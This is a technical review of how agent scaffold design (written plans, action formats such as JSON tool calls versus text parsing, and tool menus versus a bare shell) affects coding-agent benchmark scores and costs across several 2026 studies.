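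The experiment tests 22 agent setups with four models on two benchmarks, for a total of 176 combinations. Twenty of the setups pair one of five strategies for handling history, ranging from no trimming to a combination of placeholders, retrieval and summaries, with a context limit of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. The other two use the combined strategy with the largest limit, but one removes planning and the other replaces the tool menu with a shell. The models are Mistral-Medium-3.5 and the three sizes of Nemotron-3, and the benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

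Each run could last up to 300 steps. Because every setting got only one attempt at each task, Fan and colleagues used a statistical test for paired results. It counts the tasks each setting solved that the other didn't, and measures how easily chance could produce the difference between the two counts. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

The planning component consists of an instruction to make a plan for any nontrivial task, a reminder that is repeated until a plan exists, and a tool for updating the plan. The scaffold attaches the current plan to each new input without storing old copies in the history. Switching planning off removes all of this, but the model can still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment measures only the value of keeping a written plan in view.

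### What the written plan changed

On SWE-bench Verified, the written plan helped only the smallest model. The costs in the table are averages per task.

| Model | Score with plan | Score without | Difference | Cost with plan | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | +11.6 | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | −2.6 | $0.34 | $0.25 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | −2.0 | $2.33 | $3.31 |
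| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | −0.4 | $3.14 | $4.65 |

Only the 30B model's gain is statistically significant. The 550B model's loss of 2.0 points is a net loss of ten tasks out of 500. With the plan, the 550B model cost about 30% less per task, and Mistral's model cost 32% less.

The plan seems to have helped the small 30B model by keeping it working long enough to attempt a repair. Without a plan, its median run on SWE-bench lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. The plan also quadrupled the cost, mostly because the model was now attempting the repairs.

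The 550B model rarely gave up early, with or without a plan. Planning instead shortened its median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly by removing checks after edits. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant. The nearly unchanged score supports that, but with only one attempt per task, they can't rule out that a few of the checks had caught real errors. An operator who pays by the token might accept that risk for a 30% saving, while someone measuring the model's maximum capability might prefer to omit the plan.

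Planning may have actively harmed the 120B model. More of its runs ended without an edit with planning (24.4%) than without it (15.6%), and planning raised its cost. One possible explanation is that the model puts its effort into the plan and then stops. But the 2.6-point loss could be due to chance, and the model scored the same with and without planning on Terminal-Bench.

The other Terminal-Bench results are in the same direction as those on SWE-bench, but they add little evidence because none of the differences is significant. With planning, the 30B model solved four more of the 89 tasks, the 550B model solved one fewer, and Mistral's model solved two fewer. The savings also depended on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut the cost by only 3.6% for the 550B model but by about 40% for Mistral's.

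Fan and colleagues tested one version of the instruction and one planning tool, always with the largest context limit. A plan might help more when the scaffold deletes much of the history, because it would preserve information that the model would otherwise lose, but they didn't test this.

### Longer tasks and planning tools that developers removed

Strong models may still benefit from a written plan when the work is longer. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a to-do list to mini-SWE-agent. The list holds at most ten items, and the model may mark only one as in progress at a time. The scaffold reminds the model when it hasn't updated the list for several rounds. They tested the list on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent writes a whole program from scratch and can study how a finished version behaves. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest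 models in the study, both scored slightly higher with the list.

With the list, input tokens there rose by 21% for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although both models took slightly fewer steps. Hu and colleagues also ran every model in its non-thinking mode, without extended reasoning before acting. A model in that mode may get more out of a written list than one that can work through its plan privately, so the gains might shrink in normal use.

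Hu and colleagues' description of the tasks also helps explain why Agentless was possible. They describe issue repair as work with a fairly fixed routine, usually involving functions in a small number of files. Locating the fault, repairing it and then testing the fix is a sensible order for that work. Writing a program of tens of thousands of lines has no such obvious order, so a developer who hard-coded one would be guessing how the model should proceed.

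Guo and colleagues describe developers increasingly training models themselves to plan, check their work and recover from errors by practicing in interactive environments. Such training would make a planning tool less necessary, which is consistent with Fan and colleagues' results. However, model size in Fan and colleagues' experiment is only a rough proxy for this kind of training.

First-hand accounts from developers who dropped imposed plans, such as Martin and Anthropic's engineer, are weaker evidence. Martin rebuilt much of his program while models were also improving, so his account can't separate the effects of the two changes. The engineer, who dropped the sprints but kept the planner, judged the results by the applications produced rather than by repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. Such accounts are also biased toward successful removals, since a developer who deletes a planning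 tool and sees no difference has little reason to write about it.

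## Action formats: text parsing and native tool calling

Even a scaffold that imposes no plan has to turn the model's reply into something a computer can run. With text-parsed actions, the older method, the model writes ordinary text in a required layout and the scaffold extracts the command from it. With native tool calling, the model uses a structured call format that it learned in training and that its API supports. Either format can make a sensible command fail, and some formats also limit how much the model can do in one reply.

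### One test run, written both ways

Suppose the model wants to run a single test of the `requests` library. In a text format that marks commands with tags, its reply might look like this:

```
The fix is in place, so I will run the test for bytes methods.

<bash>
pytest tests/test_requests.py -k "bytes_method"
</bash>
```

With native tool calling, the explanation remains ordinary text and the action arrives separately, roughly in this form:

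```
{
  "name": "bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "pytest tests/test_requests.py -k \"bytes_method\""
  }
}
```

This is JSON, a common notation for structured data. The quotation marks inside the command need backslashes because JSON also uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text starts and ends.

| Stage | Text-parsed action | Native tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The scaffold puts the layout rules and an example in the prompt | The scaffold sends a schema with each tool's name, description and argument types |
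| Extraction | The scaffold searches the reply for the tags | The model provider's software separates the call from the text |
| Validation | The scaffold counts the commands and often accepts exactly one | The scaffold or the provider checks the tool's name and arguments |
| Error message | The scaffold sends a new message repeating the rules | The scaffold returns the error as the result of that call |
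| Retry | The model writes the whole reply again | The model issues a corrected call |

With native tool calling, the model still generates a string of tokens, but the provider's software parses it into a call instead of the scaffold. Some providers also constrain the model so that it can only produce valid JSON. A valid call can still name a file that doesn't exist, and the scaffold then treats it like any other failed command. Fan and colleagues, for example, return every tool error to the model as an observation, so a bad call never crashes the run.

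### How a good command gets lost

A text parser can go wrong even when the model has chosen the right action:

- The reply contains two commands, one to run the test and one to read a log, but the scaffold allows only one. A strict parser rejects both. A lenient one runs the first and drops the second, and the model may assume that both ran.
- The model quotes the faulty code in one marked block and puts its command in another. A parser that takes the first block tries to run the quoted code.
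- The model uses a command to write a documentation file, and the file's text includes the marker that ends a command. The parser stops there and runs half a command.

A rejected reply wastes a model call, and some scaffolds also count it as a step. One lost step hardly matters in a run of 250, but it is a tenth of a run limited to ten. Repeated rejections can also end a run, as in SWE-agent, which stopped after three malformed replies in a row.

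It is hard to say how often format errors alone cause a failure. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduced the harder benchmark of that name, used GPT-5 to sort unresolved runs by cause, based on their last 20 turns. GPT-5 classified 38.8% of Gemini 2.5's failures as tool errors. That category probably includes well-formed calls with the wrong arguments, so the share due to format would be smaller.

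JSON brings a problem of its own when the argument is code. Take this line of Python, which replaces line breaks with spaces:

```
text = re.sub(r"\n", " ", text)
```

As a JSON string, it becomes:

```
"text = re.sub(r\"\\n\", \" \", text)"
```

If the model leaves out one backslash before the `n`, the decoder puts a real line break in the middle of the pattern and Python reports a syntax error. If the model adds an extra backslash where a line of the program should end, Python receives a backslash and the letter n instead of a new line, and fails again. A long file has hundreds of places to make these mistakes. In a tagged text block, the model can write the code as it will appear in the file, though it may still have to follow the shell's quoting rules.

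Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, measured how much the second kind of slip can cost. They gave 14 models 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In one setting, the models made native JSON calls. In the other, they wrote a Python script that made the calls and passed it as text to a command-running tool. These are seven of the results:

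| Model (date of version) | JSON calls | Script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 66.7% | 68.3% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 |

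The three models with large losses wrote `\n` where their scripts needed real line breaks, so their multi-line scripts failed. Patel and colleagues describe a divide between generations of models, but release date can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini, which made the mistake, is seven months newer than GPT-5-nano, which didn't.

JSON calls raised GPT-4o's score by 27 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by almost 11. This reversal fits the claim about rigid scaffolds, except that here the restrictive format is the native one. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is weak evidence, however.

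GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower with JSON calls than GPT-4o did. This is odd for a much stronger model, and the benchmark's comparison against a reference answer may explain more of the gap than the format does. Each score has a margin of error of four to six points, and Patel and colleagues make no claim about any single model. The functions were also stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so no model had to react to a result.

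### One action per reply

SWE-agent and many other early text protocols allow only one command per reply, so each action requires a full model call and counts toward the run's step limit.

An action format's overhead depends on how much a single action can do. A shell command can chain several operations or run a loop. On one of the two office-work benchmarks in *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents with only a shell made a median of 7.5 calls per task, while agents with only a catalogue of functions made 13.0. On the other benchmark the medians were close (12.8 and 14.0), but 16.2% of the catalogue agents' calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.3% of the shell agents' calls.

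The limit is much tighter when each action is a single function call. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), agents produced training data by working with simulated applications. One format allowed one JSON call per step, with no computation in between, and the other let the agent write Python with loops and conditions. Of the 7,979 discarded JSON runs, 25.76% exceeded the step limit, compared with 0.02% of the discarded Python runs. These are shares of discarded runs, so they don't directly measure success rates, but they suggest that many tasks didn't fit into the allowed number of single calls.

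Patel and colleagues found a similar advantage for scripts when each call depended on the one before. In chains of 12 or more calls, scripts scored 18.8 points higher than JSON calls. But the stand-in functions computed nothing, so the models had to work out the intermediate values from their own knowledge. A coding agent can't use its own knowledge to work out what is in a file it hasn't opened.

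### Parallel calls

Native interfaces usually let the model issue several calls in one reply. Each call has an identifier, so the scaffold can run the calls in parallel and still match each result to its call. Fan and colleagues' scaffold runs calls in parallel only for tools that read, such as file viewing and search, because two simultaneous edits could conflict. The calls must also be independent. A model can open three files at once, but it has to see a file before it can choose which line to edit.

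Native calling has limits here too. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task needed between 70 and 72 of them at once, but made all 100 requested calls with a script. Few repairs need 70 simultaneous calls. On 32 tasks that needed 7 to 48 calls, ten of the 14 models made no mistakes with JSON, although GPT-5 got only 71.9% of the tasks right.

Hu and colleagues recorded how often models use this freedom in real repairs. They ran the same 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a coding agent with many more built-in tools. The table gives averages per task:

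| Model | Scaffold | Steps | Tool calls | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | mini-SWE-agent | 31.1 | 30.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Max | OpenCode | 36.0 | 39.9 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | mini-SWE-agent | 43.6 | 42.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | OpenCode | 37.4 | 72.2 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 61.8 | 60.1 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenCode | 32.0 | 70.4 | 2.20 |

OpenCode allows multiple tool calls per step. The older Qwen3-Max rarely made more than one there, while Qwen3.7-Max averaged almost two.

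That didn't lead to a much higher score. Qwen3.7-Max resolved eight more of the 300 tasks in OpenCode, a gain of 2.67 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 34.3% compared with 33.7%. OpenCode's advantage had been about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, so it shrank while the number of calls per step grew. If parallel calls were the main source of the advantage, we would expect it to have grown too. The two scaffolds differ in many other ways, though, so parallel calls may still have helped a little.

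Making more calls per step also didn't always save tokens. Qwen3.7-Max used about twice as many input tokens per task in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent (1.52 million against 0.77 million), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a third fewer in OpenCode.

Hu and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent as limited to roughly one call per step, but the limit isn't strict. In their ProgramBench results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 182 calls in 142 steps with this scaffold, while Qwen3.7-Max stayed at one call per step.

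### Reasoning that disappears between turns

SWE-agent's history included the model's written thoughts, but newer reasoning models do much of their thinking before the visible reply, and their interfaces often return that thinking separately or hide it. If a text scaffold saves only the visible reply, the next prompt contains the model's command and the resulting output but not the alternatives it considered, so the model may have to work them out again.

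Native interfaces can preserve this reasoning across a series of tool calls, but switching to them isn't enough by itself. The scaffold must also send the reasoning back in the form the provider expects.

It is unclear how much the loss affects scores. A model can put its main reasons in the visible reply, and it can often reconstruct them from the code it has changed. Hu and colleagues ran their comparison without extended reasoning, so it can't answer this question.

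### Comparisons on the same model

Comparing a model's scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent wouldn't isolate the effect of the action format. The developers moved from text parsing in version 1 to tool calls in version 2, but the versions also differ in temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's output. Version 1 runs set it to zero where the model allows that, and version 2 runs leave it unset. SWE-bench, which uses this scaffold to compare models on Verified, warns on its website that results from the two versions are "not necessarily comparable". It gives no paired scores that would show how much they differ.

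Tool calls can also fail completely. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) excluded Gemini 3 Pro's results with mini-SWE-agent 2.0.0 as corrupted, because the model had failed every task. The cause was almost certainly a technical fault, since a model that strong wouldn't score zero for lack of coding ability, but anyone who took the score at face value would have blamed the model.

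Cline, which makes a coding agent, reports the opposite. After it switched from text parsing to native calls, it saw a "significant reduction in failed operations" with OpenAI's gpt-5-codex. Requests also became about 15% smaller, because the prompt no longer had to include the tool descriptions. Cline is describing its own product and gives no task count or resolve rate, so its report is better evidence that native calls reduce failures than that they improve scores.

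Hu and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They gave mini-SWE-agent a native tool-calling layer with four file tools. On the 200 ProgramBench tasks, Qwen3.7-Max gained 4.57 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 3.54. But the format and the tools changed together, so the new tools may account for most of the gains.

The largest format effects come from models that had not yet learned to call tools. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They adapted SWE-agent to four text formats and ran 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times in each format. To get the models started, they supplied the first three steps of another model's run.

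| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown only | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML tags only | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown for reasoning, XML tags for actions | 33.00% | 42.00% |

Markdown is the light formatting used in many documentation files. Given the same tasks and tools, Qwen's model resolved more than seven times as many tasks with the mixed format as with JSON. This is a clear case of under-elicitation, because a tester who used only JSON would have concluded that the model could barely repair code.

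These numbers don't show that native JSON calls hurt a finished model, which has been trained to make them. The JSON version also forced the model to put its reasoning inside the structure, whereas native calling structures only the action. In that respect, native calling is closer to the mixed format, which performed better.

Several other comparisons found smaller effects. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which restricting coding agents to output only code changed pass rates by less than 3 points. They also cite *CodeAct* (2024), which reported up to 20% higher success with code actions on tasks that need several tools. The size of the effect seems to depend on how much the task gains from combining calls, and an ordinary repair may gain little when the agent has a shell.

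### The pull of JSON

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested two notations more compact than JSON. TOON replaces most of JSON's braces and quotation marks with indentation and table-like rows, and TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it by name. The study covered four benchmarks and five setups of open models, including Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning. All the calls, including those in JSON, were parsed from text because providers' native interfaces produce calls only in JSON.

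In the first experiment, the models read tool descriptions and results in the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON. TRON cut total tokens by up to 27%, but the setup with the largest cut, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, also lost the most accuracy, 14 points. TOON cut total tokens by 2 to 18% and lowered accuracy by 1 to 9 points.

In the second experiment, the models also had to write their calls in the new notation. On multi-turn tasks, a reply the parser couldn't read led to another round of reasoning, action and output, which used more tokens than the compact notation had saved. Qwen3-32B used 8 to 11% more tokens than with JSON in three of its four combinations of notation and reasoning mode. With TOON, most models also stopped producing proper parallel calls.

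Kutschka and Geiger attribute models' skill with JSON to the large amount of it in training data. They suspect that smaller models have seen too little TOON, which could explain why Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on part of BFCL when it only had to read TOON. But the same model gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON on another benchmark, so unfamiliarity can't be the only factor. They also cite an experiment by McMillan, which found no significant overall difference between four notations in 9,649 trials of writing database queries with 11 models. The gap between the leading models and the open ones was 21 points, much larger than any effect of notation.

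### How benchmarks score a malformed call

The penalty for a format error can vary widely between benchmarks. In Patel and colleagues' BFCL tests, a script that crashes scores zero, even if every function and argument in it is right. But the scorer ignores punctuation and capitalization when it compares arguments.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines 199 tasks from five tool-use benchmarks that expect calls in three layouts: a bracketed list of functions, JSON between tags, and ReAct-style labelled text. Fixed parsers score the replies, and no second model judges what a malformed reply was meant to do. A model could therefore choose the right function and still score low if the tester paired it with the wrong layout.

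SWE-bench scores only the final patch, so a malformed call uses up a turn and some tokens, but the model can still solve the task if it recovers. A format that lowers a model's BFCL score by 20 points may therefore do much less harm when the model can correct its failed calls.

A chance to retry doesn't guarantee recovery, however, at least for small models. Zhou and colleagues also intercepted each model's first call, returned an error such as a timeout or malformed JSON, and scored the next attempt. Such errors lowered accuracy by roughly 30% across 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The errors came from the simulated tool rather than the models' own formatting, and larger models may cope better.

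### Why text formats survive

The main advantage of a text format is that it works with any model that can follow the layout. The SWE-agent project presents this as a strength of mini-SWE-agent, which "doesn't even need to use the tool-calling interface of the LMs". Cline still uses text for models without native tool calling. A single text protocol also lets someone comparing many models give them all the same instructions.

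Equal instructions don't guarantee equal difficulty, though, especially if the syntax is unusual. The agents in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) write their actions in a small purpose-built programming language. In one SWE-bench Lite run, Qwen3.6 Plus got an error because it used `println`, a printing command that several popular languages have but this one lacks, although any programmer reading the run could tell what the model meant to do.

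Native calls make the test depend on each provider's software instead. The provider decides how to present the tool descriptions to the model and how to parse its calls, and the tester often can't inspect either process. The provider can also change these processes while the model and scaffold stay the same. Native calling isn't necessarily easier for the model, either, as o3-mini's suspected confusion over OpenAI's tool-call format suggests.

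A tester could check whether the action format affects a model's score by running a small sample of tasks in both formats and counting rejected calls as well as resolved tasks. If the text format produces many rejections and the native one few, the parser is a likely cause of a lower score in the text format. If neither produces many, a difference in scores probably has another cause, such as the number of calls per turn or the tools available.

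## Narrow tool menus and the general-purpose shell

A model can only call the tools that its scaffold offers, whatever format it uses for the calls. A tool menu strictly limits the model if it leaves out an action that the model needs and can't reproduce with the tools it has. For example, a model that can read, search and edit files but not run code may write an excellent test, but it can't run the test to see whether it passes.

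When a model also has a shell, the same three tools are only conveniences and don't limit what it can do. They may help a model that is clumsy with the shell or slow down one that isn't.

Even a general-purpose shell can be restricted. Fan and colleagues' scaffold blocks destructive commands such as `rm -rf`, and Hu and colleagues ran most of their tests without network access. A tester therefore needs to check what the shell allows.

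### One renaming job

Suppose a project uses the function name `parse_date` in five files, and the model wants to change it to `parse_timestamp`. With a shell, it can do the whole job in one action:

```
grep -rlw "parse_date" src | xargs sed -i 's/\bparse_date\b/parse_timestamp/g' && git diff && pytest -q
```

This finds the files that contain the name, replaces it in all of them, prints the changes and runs the tests.

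A model using the file tools in Fan and colleagues' scaffold first makes a search call to find the five files. The scaffold rejects edits to any file the model hasn't read in full, so the model needs five reading calls before it can make the five editing calls. It then runs the tests through the shell, for a total of 12 calls instead of one. The model can request all five readings in one reply, but if it edits one file at a time, the job still takes eight replies. The full text of all five files also goes into the history.

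The longer route has advantages. The `sed` command changes every match, including an unrelated function with the same name, and the model sees the damage only afterwards. With the file tools, the model reads each file before changing it. A model that often gets such commands wrong may also do better with 12 simple calls than with one complicated command.

Mixing the two routes can also cause edits to fail. If the model changes a file through the shell, the file no longer matches the scaffold's record, and the scaffold blocks further edits with the editing tool until the model reads the file again.

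If the scaffold removes the shell and keeps the file tools, the model can still rename the function in 11 calls, but it can't run the tests, however many calls it makes.

### The case for code as an action language

*CodeAct* (2024) is the standard argument for a general action language. In this design, the model acts by writing Python code instead of choosing from a list of functions. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output or the error message. The model can store a result in a variable for the next operation, repeat an operation in a loop and use existing libraries.

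Code has two possible benefits. It lets the model combine many actions in one step and do things that the scaffold's designer didn't think of. A shell offers both, since the model can use it to write and run programs.

For a model that already has a shell, switching to Python seems mainly to save steps. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six tool sets on 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live, a version of SWE-bench designed to limit contamination. They ran three models ten times on each task with each tool set, for 11,700 runs in total. Agents that acted only through Python took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with only a shell, but resolved a similar share of the tasks. Of the 100 Python actions the researchers inspected, 97 did things the shell agents could also do.

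### A catalogue with and without a shell

Few studies have tested tool menus directly. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* points out that the successors to SWE-bench vary the difficulty, programming language and type of task, but not the agent's tools.

*Is Bash All You Need?* provides the clearest test of exclusion, though mostly on office work. It uses two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, where the agent uses shared services and messages simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted them with several kinds of access. The scores below include partial credit:

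| Benchmark and model | Catalogue only | Catalogue called from a program | Catalogue and shell | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 45.5% | 44.6% |

Adding a shell to the catalogue of specialised tools raised both models' scores by more than 20 points on TheAgentCompany and by about 6 on APEX-Agents. Removing the specialised tools and keeping the shell then made no detectable difference. The lack of a shell, rather than the presence of specialised tools, had limited these two models.

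The programs column helps separate the two benefits in the CodeAct argument. In that version, the model could write Python with loops and variables, but the program could act only through the catalogue's functions. This recovered about a third of the gap for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany and none of it in the other three cases. Combining calls was therefore not enough, and most of the shell's advantage probably came from actions the catalogue didn't include. On TheAgentCompany, part of the shortfall may instead come from difficulty with the interface, since only 65.2% of these program calls succeeded, compared with over 90% of calls in the other versions. But on APEX-Agents, 86.2% succeeded, and the scores were still no better than with direct calls.

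The size of the gap also depends on who wrote the tool catalogue. TheAgentCompany doesn't include one, so the researchers wrote their own with 60 tools. Another team might have covered more of what the tasks need. APEX-Agents came with its own 20 tools, and the gap was much smaller there.

In another version, the models had a shell and a permanent folder where they could save the tools they wrote and use them on later tasks. Opus 4.8 wrote 21 tools on TheAgentCompany and reused 12 of them, but the saved tools brought no detectable gain in score, apparently because these models could write what they needed each time.

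The experiment shows that a narrow menu can limit strong models. Both models are strong, so it can't show whether the same menu would have helped when models were weaker.

### Removing the tools beside the shell

Fan and colleagues' comparison of eight tools with a bare shell does include weaker models, though it tests conveniences rather than exclusion. The costs and the Terminal-Bench results complicate the change of sign within the Nemotron family. Each cell gives the result with the full menu and then with only the shell:

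| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

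On SWE-bench, all the differences except the 120B model's are statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's difference is significant. The 550B model's gain there is five of 89 tasks, and Mistral's is six.

The 30B model cost less to run with only a shell because it stopped working early. It called file tools that were no longer available, which helped shorten its average Terminal-Bench run from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench, 75.4% of its runs ended before it edited a file, up from 27.8% with the full menu. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't reliably turn its plans into shell commands, so the file tools gave it actions it could use.

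The 550B model worked more efficiently, making 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it returned to already-edited files fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a capable model's ability to put several operations into one command or script, whereas the file tools split the same work into many small exchanges.

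This explains the lower cost well but the higher score less well. All four models went back to edited files less often when they had only a shell, including the two that did worse on both benchmarks. Making fewer, larger changes therefore isn't enough to improve a model's results.

With only a shell, Mistral's model did much worse on SWE-bench but possibly better on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues link this difference to how the model worked when it had every tool. It used the shell for most of its actions on Terminal-Bench but for only 40.4% on SWE-bench, where it relied more on the tools for reading, searching and editing. Without those tools, it failed to find the right code in 41.4% of its unresolved SWE-bench runs, up from 16.0% with them.

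That shows where the runs failed, but not why. A shell can search and read the same files, and this model could evidently use one on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that, besides size, a model's training and earlier exposure to particular tools may matter.

### What else changed with the tools

The experiment has an important confound. When the model edits a Python file with the full menu's editing tools, the scaffold automatically checks the file for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, and adds the results to its reply. It doesn't check edits made through the shell. The shell-only version therefore lost these checks along with the tools, and its prompt included an instruction to reread each file after changing it.

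Some of the 30B and Mistral models' losses might come from the missing checks rather than the missing tools. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 3 points when a similar syntax check was removed. But the missing checks are unlikely to explain most of the loss here, because so many of the shell-only runs ended before the model had edited anything.

Because of the confound, the 550B model's improvement has several possible explanations. The model may have done better despite losing the checks, which would strengthen the case for the shell. Or it may have benefited from no longer having to read a whole file before first editing it, which would mean a rule attached to the tools was the problem. The checks may also have prompted some of the extra edits that disappeared in the shell-only version. A shell with automatic checks on every changed file would help separate these explanations, but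 Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

The versions also differed in smaller ways. The full version can run up to eight reading and searching calls at once, but shell commands do not run in parallel. Its instructions also steered the model toward the specialised tools. Fan and colleagues say they measured the effect of a complete interface, not of the number of tools.

Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. One of their tool sets combined a shell with simple tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files. They designed these tools to do only what ordinary shell commands could already do. All three models resolved a similar share of tasks with and without these tools.

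The tools did make results more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, the measured rate of solving a task in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1 to 3 percentage points on such measures. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that conveniences help weaker models most. But the resolve rates showed no loss close to the 30B Nemotron's 15 points, so a small model doesn't necessarily do much worse when it has only a shell.

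### File tools for two strong models

Hu and colleagues' tool-registry experiment gives a reason not to assume that strong models are always better off with a bare shell. The four file tools that they added to mini-SWE-agent read part of a file, write a file, make a local edit and find files by name. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program, both models scored higher with them:

| Model | Shell only | With file tools | Gain | Change in steps | Change in input tokens |
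|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 47.45 | +4.57 | +1.7% | +8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 48.68 | +3.54 | +15.4% | +19.0% |

These tools also added nothing the shell couldn't already do. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to more structured work on the files. That would make sense for this benchmark, because a model that has to create and revise many files may benefit more from dedicated writing and editing tools than one that changes a few lines in an existing project.

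The native tool calling that came with the tools may account for some of the gain, but probably not by letting the models make more calls at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 1.28 calls per step before the change and 1.24 after it, while Qwen3.7-Max's average rose only slightly, from 1.00 to 1.14. Native calling might have helped in other ways, such as making it easier to pass long pieces of code to a tool.

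DeepSeek-V4-Pro also worked for longer with the new tools, and the extra steps may have raised its score. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much of a 4-point gain could be chance. Both models improved, which is some reassurance, but two models on one benchmark aren't enough to show whether the tools help strong models generally.

The difference from Fan and colleagues' 550B result could come from the tasks, the models or the tools. Hu and colleagues mention no rule in their tool description that the model must read a whole file before editing it. Menus with nearly the same tool names can place quite different demands on the model.

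A common compromise is to give the model a shell and a short menu of other tools. The scaffold in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tools, but a model typically gets only two, a shell and an editor. Which tools it gets depends on the model family. Another of the fifteen, a tool for thinking, is only for older models that can't reason between tool calls.

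### Developers who shortened their tool lists

The best-known report of this kind is *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, from Vercel, which makes a platform for web developers. It describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions by writing database queries. The agent's original code listed 17 tools, including ones for searching a catalogue of the data, planning a query and checking its syntax. The developers had expected the model to get lost in the data's structure, so they gave it selected summaries. In December 2025, they reported replacing the old tools with a shell that let the model read the underlying documentation files itself. They called this "a single tool", although the new code also keeps a tool for running database queries.

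On five test questions, the old agent answered four correctly and the new one answered all five. The average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000. Both versions of the published code use Claude Opus 4.5, so a better model doesn't explain the change.

The two agents' success rates differ by only one question, and an agent that is right 80% of the time will get five out of five about a third of the time by luck. The evidence that the new agent is faster is somewhat better, though much of it comes from one very bad run. On the question that the old agent failed, it took 724 seconds and 100 steps, while the new one took 141 seconds and 19 steps. Vercel's published average of about 12 steps for the old agent also doesn't quite fit with that run, because a single run of 100 steps among five would bring the average to at least 20.

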